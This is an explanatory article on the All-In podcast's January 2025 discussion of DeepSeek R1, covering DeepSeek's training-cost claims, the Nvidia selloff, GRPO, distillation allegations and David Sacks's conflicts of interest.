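# The All-In Podcast on DeepSeek R1, chip export controls and the US–China AI race (January 2025)

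## What did the All-In hosts say about DeepSeek, and who was speaking?

All-In is a weekly American podcast on which four investors discuss technology, business and politics. Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg started it in 2020. The New York Times, in *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), reported six million downloads a month and roughly $21 million in ticket sales for the podcast's yearly conference.

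Calacanis, the moderator, invests in start-ups and was an early backer of Uber. Palihapitiya runs the investment firm Social Capital, and Friedberg runs Ohalo, a plant-breeding company. Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal in its early days and later co-founded the venture-capital firm Craft Ventures. In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, picked him as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The show discussed the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1 in episodes published on 25 and 31 January 2025. One of the speakers, Sacks, was then in his first two weeks as a government official, and several of the others had investments in the industry.

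### DeepSeek and its models

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Further training on examples of good answers turns it into a chatbot. DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. DeepSeek released a general language model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024 and built R1 on top of it.

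R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it was trained to work through a problem in written steps before answering. OpenAI had previewed the first such model, o1, in September 2024. The extra training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. In DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer earns a reward. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers that beat the average become more likely. The usual method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need that network, so it uses less memory.

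R1 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it. The hosts called it "open source", which is a slightly loose use of the term because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. Palihapitiya and Friedberg both said that R1 would run on a personal computer. The smaller models DeepSeek released alongside R1 can, but the full R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 670 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a typical personal computer has.

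The two episodes fall inside a crowded fortnight:

- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek released R1, on the day of Trump's inauguration.
- **21 January:** OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years.
- **23 January:** Trump signed executive orders on AI, on crypto and on his science council. Sacks joined All-In the same day to explain them.
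- **25 January:** All-In published that episode.
- **27 January:** Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value.
- **28 January:** Sacks said on Fox News that DeepSeek had probably trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation.
- **31 January:** All-In published its main DeepSeek discussion. Palihapitiya referred to Meta's results of 29 January as "yesterday", so the recording dates from the 30th.

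### 25 January: DeepSeek as an argument against Stargate

In the first episode, *Trump's First Week*, DeepSeek came up only to support a point in an argument about Stargate. Elon Musk and the investor Gavin Baker had publicly doubted that Stargate's partners had the money, and Calacanis asked that week's guest, Thomas Laffont, a co-founder of the investment firm Coatue, about this. Laffont thought the financing was the easy part, because companies pay for data centres one at a time, with debt as well as equity, and he expected the largest American technology companies to make $312 billion of capital investment in 2025 alone. He cared more about whether $500 billion could earn a return, and he was optimistic, mainly because of ChatGPT's hold on its market. Calacanis found the rival chatbots nearly interchangeable and did not see where the return would come from.

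Palihapitiya said a Chinese company had just matched o1 for millions of dollars, while the American model had taken billions. He argued that if the price of a given level of ability was falling that fast, a large budget did not show progress. An oil company can estimate roughly what it must spend from the depth of the well and the hardness of the rock, he said, but a figure like $500 billion for AI has no similar basis. He called the spending pledge more of a gimmick than a technical commitment and warned that it could embarrass the president if it achieved little.

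The weak point is the comparison of millions with billions, which sets the cost of one training run against something much broader. Sacks rebutted it on the next show. He had no chance to on this one because he joined at about 1:50, straight from the Oval Office, and talked about the executive orders and the inauguration without mentioning DeepSeek.

### 31 January: Sacks's synthesis

By the second episode, DeepSeek was the main topic. The chapter list from All-In (2025) shows Sacks breaking in at 13:34, while the guest, Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick, was speaking. The DeepSeek segment runs from 15:38 to 50:14. Sacks left when it ended, just before the others discussed China and the US export controls that restrict chip sales there. He had mentioned the controls only briefly, saying that DeepSeek's founder might have bought many of his chips legally before the rules covered them. The other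 men gave the opinions on whether the controls work.

In All-In's *DeepSeek Panic, US vs China, OpenAI $40B?, and Doge Delivers*, Sacks summarized his conversations with what he called the top people in AI. Those people were not neutral. Sacks mentioned that one of them, the investor Brad Gerstner, whom he relied on for information about training costs, held a stake in OpenAI.

He began with why a model release had become world news. He thought it was because DeepSeek was Chinese and had given its model away, and that the story would probably have been much smaller if either had been missing. DeepSeek's being Chinese drew in people abroad who liked the idea of America losing the race, and here he pointed to TikTok's international audience. The open release drew in people who favoured open models or disliked OpenAI, and who enjoyed seeing OpenAI's product offered at about a twentieth of the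 price. This is a guess about motives, and he gave no figures for it, but it does account for something a purely technical explanation would miss, namely that V3 had attracted far less attention when it came out a month earlier.

Sacks then said it was true, and surprising, that the second company to release a full reasoning model was Chinese. (Google had released an experimental one in December 2024, which Sacks counted as a prototype.) He thought people in the industry who had put China six to twelve months behind would now say three to six. He considered the $6 million training cost overhyped and wanted it "debunked". He also thought the picture of DeepSeek as a plucky upstart doing the world a favour was overhyped, arguing that giving the model away is a sensible way for a company that is behind to undercut the leaders.

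### Where the speakers differed

The speakers disagreed most sharply over how much of R1 was original. Palihapitiya thought American companies had grown lazy on easy money while scarcity forced DeepSeek to be clever. His two examples were GRPO and DeepSeek's use of PTX, a low-level instruction language, in place of parts of CUDA, the software through which most developers program Nvidia's chips. GRPO is a fair example, but PTX is a weaker one because it is Nvidia's own language and ties programmers to Nvidia's chips just as firmly as CUDA does. Kalanick had read DeepSeek's paper and was impressed; it did not sound to him like the work of people who had taken something. Sacks granted that the team was very smart and had innovated, but he called it a "fast follower" and thought distillation had helped.

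Kalanick returned to this after Sacks had left. He said that when Uber was in China, local competitors copied each new feature within two weeks, and later within one. He argued that a company that copies that fast eventually runs out of things to copy and has to start inventing. On this view, the fast follower Sacks described and the inventor Palihapitiya described could be the same company a few years apart. But this is one executive's recollection of competition in ride-hailing, and it is weak evidence of how far along DeepSeek was.

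They also disagreed about who would make money. Calacanis argued most firmly that models would all become open and cheap, like computer storage, and that the profit would go to the applications built on them. Friedberg leaned the same way, but also expected the gains to spread to the wider economy, as they had with electricity. Palihapitiya said a new company should first build a "shim", a layer of software that lets it swap one model for another. Kalanick saw openings in applications and developers' tools, and expected people to use much more AI as it got cheaper.

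Sacks agreed that falling prices could raise total spending, but he did not accept the rest of their argument. He thought it premature to say that being at the frontier brought no reward, because R1 matched a model that OpenAI had released four months earlier, OpenAI had since moved on to o3, and the leading companies now had good reason to make distillation harder.

The hosts differed more in their feelings about OpenAI's complaint of copying than over the facts. Calacanis had no sympathy for OpenAI because, he said, it had taken everyone else's content and abandoned its open-source mission, which a Chinese company was now carrying out. A few minutes later he also called DeepSeek's work stolen, and he seemed comfortable holding both views. Friedberg saw Calacanis's point about OpenAI. Palihapitiya sympathized with the company, which might have been celebrating a rise in usage that came partly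 from a rival.

All of this discussion was about competition and investment. In the nearly one hour from the start of the DeepSeek segment to the end of the later one on OpenAI's fundraising, nobody mentioned that developers might lose control of such systems or that someone might misuse them. Palihapitiya came closest at about 37 minutes, when he imagined the Biden administration demanding identity checks on people who use AI models, which he presented as a bad idea that would slow innovation. The omission matters more for R1 than it would have for o1, because R1's weights are public, and a developer cannot recall downloaded weights or check who is running them.

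### What the other speakers had at stake

Before making his case for OpenAI on 25 January, Laffont told listeners that he was an investor in it. Palihapitiya was less clear about his own interest as an early backer of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models and competes with Nvidia. During the DeepSeek segment he warned that everyone guessing at the training cost had an incentive, and gave the example of a chip analyst who is bullish on Nvidia, but he did not mention Groq at that point. He then called it "nuts" to rely on a single chip and a single software framework, which is also an argument for buying from Groq. He did not bring up his involvement until about the one-hour mark, when he spoke, on another point, of how "we designed our chip" (the machine transcript misspells Groq as "Grok", the name of Musk's chatbot). His link to Groq does not make him wrong about Nvidia, but listeners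 needed to know about it. In December 2025 Groq announced that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia and that its founder, Jonathan Ross, would join Nvidia.

Calacanis had a smaller interest on the other side of the copyright dispute. He said he would probably accept $2,500 for three years' use of his book under a licensing deal between HarperCollins and Microsoft.

### Sacks's office and his investments

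Sacks held a newly created post. Fortune (2024) reported Trump's announcement that Sacks would guide policy on AI and crypto and lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). He was an unpaid, part-time "special government employee", which allowed him to stay at Craft. Senator Warren's office (2025) says he started work around 20 January 2025.

On the 25 January show, he said the government's ethics review was unfinished, so he was in "listening mode" and could not yet shape policy. He expected that to take another couple of weeks. His verdict on DeepSeek, recorded a week later, is therefore poor evidence of what the administration had decided.

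The conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver. Sacks's first waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covers "any conflict of interest" in general matters concerning the digital-asset industry, according to The Lever. Weiss (2025) reported that by that date Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. A second waiver covered AI. The New York Times dates both waivers to March, while *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* dates the AI waiver to June.

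The New York Times published the longest account of what Sacks kept. It counted 708 technology investments, held directly or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The AI waiver had classed only 11 of those as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware. That gap depends a good deal on definitions, since in 2025 almost every software company advertised some AI. A more serious problem is that Sacks agreed to sell holdings that included Meta, Amazon and Musk's AI company xAI, but his filings do not show when he sold them. It is therefore unclear whether he still owned shares in DeepSeek's American competitors when he judged the company on air.

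Kathleen Clark, a government-ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied on All-In that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in promising positions, that the job had cost him money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. His spokeswoman told the Times that the conflict-of-interest story was false and that the office had told him to sell some kinds of AI investment and not others.

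The podcast was part of the dispute. Sacks wanted All-In to host a White House AI summit in July 2025, and the show asked sponsors for $1 million each, according to the Times. The White House chief of staff insisted on a second host. The spokeswoman said All-In lost money on the event. She also said Sacks had given up the show's AI and crypto revenue, such as sponsorships, though he could still share in ticket sales.

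Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he had used up the 130 days allowed to a special government employee and would co-chair PCAST with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In June, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that he put the American lead at six to nine months, up from the three to six he had suggested after R1. In September, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fears of AI harming people, a subject the January discussion had passed over, were "becoming a panic". In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reported that Clayton would also lead a new White House "Super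 Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI.

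## Did DeepSeek build its model for $6 million, and was the Nvidia selloff justified?

DeepSeek did report a training cost of about $6 million, but only for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the general model on which it built R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024 before R1 came out, calculates the cost by multiplying the chips' running time by an assumed rental price. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

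DeepSeek wrote in the same passage that the sum excluded earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes researchers' salaries, because it covers only the rental price of the chips. The $5.576 million almost certainly leaves out the cost of training another model, too. In V3's last stage of training, DeepSeek used an early R1-type model to teach V3 to reason, but it counted only 5,000 GPU-hours for the whole stage. By DeepSeek's later figures, training a model of that type took around 100,000 GPU-hours.

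The cost of turning V3 into R1 was unknown until September 2025, when *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). An appendix to DeepSeek's own version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks down the cost, including the cost of R1-Zero, a forerunner that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
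|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 stage total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Some headlines then gave $294,000 as the cost of R1, which repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly added that this came on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. Before rounding, the two add up to $5.87 million, so "R1 cost $6 million" is nearly right if it means the final training runs, though the podcast's speakers could not have known that in January.

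### Is the number believable?

Sacks said on 31 January that a claim like this is very hard to validate. Kalanick answered that DeepSeek had described its methods in enough detail for others to test them. Kalanick had the stronger argument, at least on the computing time.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment). V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network made of many sub-networks that uses only a few of them for each token, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters count in this calculation. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by this rule took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). Spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, or about a third of the H800's peak speed in the usual 16-bit format, which is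 ordinary for a well-run cluster. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check with its own formulas and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours.

These checks cover only the run DeepSeek described. They can't show how many failed or exploratory runs came before it, which is one reason estimates of V3's cost differ so much. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gave a range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

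### Three ways of comparing it

Palihapitiya's comparison of millions with billions was the loosest of the three. In Speak AI's transcript of the 25 January show, he also said that developers could now do things for a thousandth of what they had spent six months earlier. Meta's Llama 3.1 is a good test of that claim because Meta had released it almost exactly six months before the show. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) put the training of Llama 3.1's largest version at 30.84 million GPU-hours, for performance comparable to or worse than V3's. That is eleven times DeepSeek's total, a big saving but far less than a thousandfold.

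Most of the saving seems to come from V3's mixture-of-experts design. The largest Llama 3.1 model uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, about eleven times the 37 billion that V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Google researchers had used the same basic design years earlier. DeepSeek's engineering contribution was to refine it and make it work at low cost on chips with slower connections.

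Calacanis set the $6 million against $80–100 million for GPT-4, which at least compares one training run with another. But the article linked for this comparison in All-In's show notes is about a different Chinese company, 01.AI, which said it had trained a rival to GPT-4 for $3 million. The article's OpenAI figure may also be low. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. The larger problem with the comparison is that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling quickly for everyone since then.

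Sacks objected that people were comparing DeepSeek's final run with American companies' total spending. He was right, and DeepSeek's own caveat supports him. He suggested tens of millions of dollars as the fair American figure, citing Dario Amodei, the founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei had just written in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions to train, and that V3 was roughly in line with the existing cost trend. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls, so he isn't a neutral source, but the Llama comparison supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek was several times cheaper than American companies had been some months before, and perhaps about ten times cheaper than the least efficient of them.

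### The 50,000 chips

Sacks then cited an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek and its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, held about 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100. Sacks broke this down into 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, and put their total value at more than $1 billion. He concluded that the story of a scrappy company building the model for $6 million was "just not true".

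SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), published the day the episode came out, largely matches what Sacks said. It puts the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. It also warns readers not to confuse 50,000 Hoppers with 50,000 H100s. The Hoppers include H20s, which are deliberately weakened chips with about 15% of the H100's raw computing speed. By that measure, the whole stock equals roughly 25,000 H100s. The two companies used the chips for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

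DeepSeek has not published a full count of its chips. It has disclosed using 2,048 H800s for V3 and 512 for R1, far fewer than Patel's total, but those figures cover only particular runs and so don't contradict him. His number remains an outsider's estimate, though it seems plausible for a company that was running several projects and a popular chatbot.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't refute the $6 million figure. The chips last for years and serve many purposes, while $5.576 million is the rent on 4% of them for under two months. Sacks had objected to comparing one company's final run with another's total spending, and here he came close to doing the same thing in reverse. His estimate is, however, evidence against the claim that anyone with $6 million could have done what DeepSeek did. Buying 2,048 chips at the average price his figures imply, $20,000 or more each, would have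 cost at least $41 million before any experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem.

Sacks said that Liang had been farsighted and bought DeepSeek's chips before the bans, but that explains only some of them. It fits the A100, the generation before Hopper. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a DeepSeek cluster of 10,000 A100s, and *DeepSeek-R1* mentions using A100s for tests on a smaller model. It also fits the H800, which Nvidia sold in China for much of 2023 until the US banned it that October. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered DeepSeek's H800s before the restrictions took effect, The Decoder reported. The explanation doesn't fit the H20, which was still legal when Sacks spoke.

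The H100 is different because Chinese companies could never simply have stocked up on it. The US government told Nvidia in August 2022 that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia's partners began shipping systems with it that autumn. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s, it must have used them outside China, for example by renting them, or received them in breach of the rules. Alternatively, Patel may have been wrong about the H100s.

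### GRPO and PTX

Palihapitiya's first example of invention under scarcity was GRPO, which he called a "totally different algorithm" from the standard PPO.

The two methods share most of their machinery, including a limit on how far a single update can move the model. They differ in what they compare an answer's reward with. PPO uses the prediction of its second network, which is often as large as the model itself, and GRPO uses the group's average. For a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, the GRPO score (or "advantage") of answer i is:

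A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose the model answers a maths problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely and, to a lesser degree, each wrong one less likely. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, the model learns nothing from them, so the problems should be neither too easy nor too hard. For R1, DeepSeek used sixteen answers per question.

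So "totally different" is an exaggeration. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO as inspired by PPO, with a very similar objective. Palihapitiya also said that GRPO performs very well. In DeepSeek's own comparison, on a 16-billion-parameter model solving maths problems, PPO at its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it nearly caught up after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is mostly that it is cheaper and easier to run.

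It was also not new in January 2025. DeepSeek had introduced it the previous February in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), citing the memory and computation that PPO's second network uses as a reason to drop that network. That fits Palihapitiya's story about scarcity. But in the same month, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere, a Canadian company that faced no chip ban, argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that PPO was needlessly complicated for language models and proposed a similar method that also compares several answers to the same question.

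His other example was that DeepSeek had "worked totally around CUDA" by using PTX. This is mostly wrong, because Nvidia's compiler also translates ordinary CUDA programs into PTX, which further software turns into code for the particular chip. Writing PTX by hand does give finer control, and his comparison with assembly language is fair.

DeepSeek used hand-written PTX only to help manage data traffic between chips. V3's experts sat on different machines, so the chips constantly had to send each other data, and without special measures they would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the processing units on each chip for this traffic and arranged the work so that the chips could communicate and compute at the same time. The PTX instructions kept the traffic from crowding the chip's cache and slowing the other units. This may be the best evidence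 for the view that necessity drove invention, because Nvidia had cut the H800's connection speed to satisfy the export rules. Palihapitiya had a reasonable point about scarcity but was wrong to say that DeepSeek had thrown CUDA out of the window.

### Could it run on a laptop?

Palihapitiya had a laptop in mind, while Friedberg meant running the full model, which needs about 670 gigabytes of memory, on a desktop computer. Compressing each parameter from one byte to four bits halves that to about 336 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Ordinary laptops at the time had 8 to 32 gigabytes. The model uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, but that doesn't help much because the next token may use different ones, so the computer has to keep them all readily accessible.

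The smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. DeepSeek made these models by further training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on 800,000 examples prepared for R1. They reason in a similar style to R1 but are much weaker. Friedberg's desktop claim came closer to the truth within weeks. In March 2025, Apple began selling a desktop with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, enough for the compressed R1, for about $9,500.

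### The selloff

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which took almost $600 billion off its value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* attributed the fall to fears that cheaper models would threaten the dominance of AI leaders, including Nvidia. If a good model needed a tenth as many chips, the world might buy far fewer of them.

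The selloff came a month after the $6 million figure was published and a week after R1 was released, which is odd timing for a reaction to the figure. The weekend before the selloff mainly changed how many people had heard of R1.

Kalanick argued that as AI gets cheaper, people will use much more of it. Sacks called this the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. But total spending on AI rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. R1's paid service cost about a twentieth as much as o1's, so customers would have to use more than twenty times as much for total spending to rise.

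R1 was one reason to expect such growth, because reasoning models like it use far more computing per answer than earlier chatbots. During R1-Zero's training, the typical response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, all of which take chips to generate.

Nvidia's sales rose, as Kalanick and Sacks expected. Its revenue was $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025 and $215.9 billion the following year, an increase of 65%. In October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. Laffont had expected the largest American technology companies to invest $312 billion in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone spent roughly $410 billion, and early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. These figures count heavily against the fear behind the selloff, and on that basis the selloff looks like a mistake. They don't prove that falling prices caused the boom,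 because better models and competition between the companies would have raised spending anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened without R1.

The hosts' prediction about the model companies has held up less well. Calacanis said that large language models were "not worth anything" and would all become open, and he quoted the investor Gavin Baker's description of them as the fastest-depreciating asset in the world. Sacks thought it was too early to say that building frontier models earned no reward. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion, up from $6 billion in 2024. Anthropic's rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion by February 2026. Both companies sell access to closed models, though customers could have used R1 or its successors almost for free. Baker's remark still holds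 for any single model, which loses most of its value when a better one appears, but the companies have kept their customers by replacing their models every few months.

However, both companies were spending more than they earned. Calacanis had asked on 25 January how anyone would get a return on $500 billion of data centres, and investors were asking the same question in the autumn of 2026. 24/7 Wall St., in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026), reported that the main index of chip shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), attributed the worst day to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and the politics of data centres. Investors had feared in January 2025 that AI companies would need too few chips, but by late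 2026 they were more worried that the companies had bought more than they could pay for.

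## Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, was trained on some text that OpenAI's models had written, and DeepSeek has acknowledged this. Nobody has published evidence that settles whether DeepSeek also queried those models on purpose to train R1. The podcast's speakers called both practices "distillation."

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model (the "student") to imitate another (the "teacher"). With language models it usually goes like this:

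1. The developer collects a large set of questions.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer throws away answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. The student trains on the answers that remain.

For a question x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y_1 to y_T, the last step adjusts the student to minimize

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, and the sum runs over the whole answer. In an older form of the method, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. That carries more information, but an outsider using a closed model mostly gets only the text. A teacher can also grade the student's answers instead of writing its own.

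An experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* shows why developers like the method. DeepSeek trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested them on AIME 2024, a maths competition for American high-school students. The version trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0%, while the version trained on examples prepared with R1 scored 72.6%.

In that experiment, a company was shrinking its own model, which is routine in the industry. Palihapitiya described the same practice on the show when Friedberg asked him to explain the term.

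A developer can also train a model on a rival's text by accident, because people have posted ChatGPT's answers all over the web since late 2022 and web crawls collect them. Sacks thought this would not violate OpenAI's terms of service or infringe its intellectual property.

OpenAI's complaint is about a more deliberate practice, in which a rival sends a model many questions through its API (the paid connection for other companies' software) and trains on the answers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models, but they also give customers the rights to the outputs they receive, so Calacanis's word "stolen" implies more than a breach of contract. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, put R1 on its own cloud service that same week, which it probably would not have done if it had considered the model stolen property.

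### Sacks's two versions

On Fox News on 28 January, an interviewer asked Sacks whether DeepSeek's progress might have involved theft of intellectual property. "It's possible," he answered, as quoted in *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models*. He then said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details of it. OpenAI had told the Financial Times that it had found such evidence but, according to Gizmodo, would not show it to the newspaper.

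Two days later, on All-In, Sacks recalled having said that distillation was "likely or possible" and that there was "some evidence" for it. That is close to his first answer on Fox and much weaker than the one that made the news. He also gave the innocent explanation, that DeepSeek had crawled the web, and said that nobody could prove either explanation from what was known. But he made it fairly clear that he believed DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, saying that everyone he had talked to agreed there had been some distillation. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of them were presumably relying on the same public clues and the same statement by OpenAI, and at least one of them, Gerstner, had money in OpenAI.

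### Why V3 answered "ChatGPT"

Sacks's main clue was that V3, when asked what model it was, had answered ChatGPT five times out of eight. This had been public since December 2024, and All-In's show notes link to a TechCrunch article about it. Eight trials give only a rough estimate of the true rate (a 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91%), but the exact rate hardly matters, because V3 would give the same answer whether DeepSeek had crawled ChatGPT's text or bought it through the API. A model learns even from ordinary articles about ChatGPT that AI assistants are often called by that name. TechCrunch cited Google's Gemini, which had claimed in Mandarin to be a chatbot made by Baidu, and that is poor evidence that Google had distilled Baidu's model.

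Developers usually fix such mistakes with training examples in which the model gives its correct name. DeepSeek lists such "self-cognition" examples among its data, so V3 may have had too few of them.

In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denied including such material on purpose. The denial covers only V3's main training on text. For the later fine-tuning, DeepSeek's earlier report on V3 named its own models and human annotators as sources. DeepSeek also put V3's knowledge cutoff at July 2024, two months before OpenAI previewed o1, so any OpenAI text in V3's main training must have come from older models, which did not reason at length as o1 does.

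### The 800,000 samples

Sacks also argued that the R1 paper was open about everything except its data. He said DeepSeek had been "quite unclear" about where the 800,000 reasoning samples it used to turn V3 into R1 came from.

According to DeepSeek's January paper, the teacher was DeepSeek's own model. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems with worked answers. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 answer each problem several times and kept only the correct answers, a procedure called rejection sampling. V3 judged some of the answers that simple rules could not mark. The other 200,000 samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from V3's fine-tuning data.

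Sacks found it remarkable that 800,000 samples could turn a base model into R1. But DeepSeek had already done much of the work by using reinforcement learning to teach reasoning to the model that wrote the reasoning samples. After training V3's base model on the samples, DeepSeek put it through another round of reinforcement learning.

The revised paper reports 804,745 samples, including 395,285 for maths and 211,129 for code, and prints several in full. It also explains the origin of the "cold-start" data, a few thousand worked examples on which DeepSeek trained R1 before reinforcement learning began. The January paper listed several ways of collecting these examples, including "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers", but did not name the models. That omission would have been a better thing for Sacks to criticize. According to the revised version, R1's forerunner R1-Zero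 generated the reasoning, human annotators rewrote some of it in a more conversational style, and V3 polished the results. DeepSeek has not released the full data, so outsiders still have to rely on its account.

### The answer that disappeared

Palihapitiya played a clip that he thought showed distillation. In it, a user asked DeepSeek's chatbot about Winston's job in Orwell's *1984*, which is to rewrite old news to suit the government, and then asked whether any real states do this. The chatbot began naming countries, but its reply vanished when it reached China. "So we know that this is distilled from some other model," Palihapitiya said, though he added that his point was a little tongue in cheek.

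A language model produces text one token at a time and cannot erase text already on the user's screen, so other software must have removed the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a separate "risk control system" that DeepSeek can run alongside the model, and a filter that checks the text after the model has begun writing would produce what the clip showed. People who download R1 and run it themselves don't get this filter. Their copies often refuse questions about Chinese politics or repeat the official line, because DeepSeek trained R1 to do so, but they don't delete an answer halfway through. The deleted text suggests that R1 learned from writing critical of China, but the open web has plenty of such writing.

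### Could DeepSeek have copied o1?

Kalanick doubted that anyone could have distilled o1 without OpenAI noticing, because it would have taken a massive number of queries. Calacanis replied that OpenAI said it had recently blocked some suspicious activity. Kalanick was unconvinced, saying that companies block suspicious activity all the time. That week, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn.

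The number of queries may be smaller than he imagined. R1's own reasoning dataset had about 600,000 answers, and a busy commercial API could handle that many without much strain. But he also mentioned in passing that companies query each other's models anyway to compare them, and that point helps DeepSeek more. DeepSeek did this openly, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to judge R1's open-ended answers on two standard benchmarks. Heavy use by DeepSeek in OpenAI's records would therefore not by itself show that DeepSeek had trained on the results.

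Nobody on the show mentioned that OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and showed users only a summary. DeepSeek could have trained on o1's final answers, but it could not simply download the full reasoning behind them, which is the most useful part of a reasoning model's output to copy.

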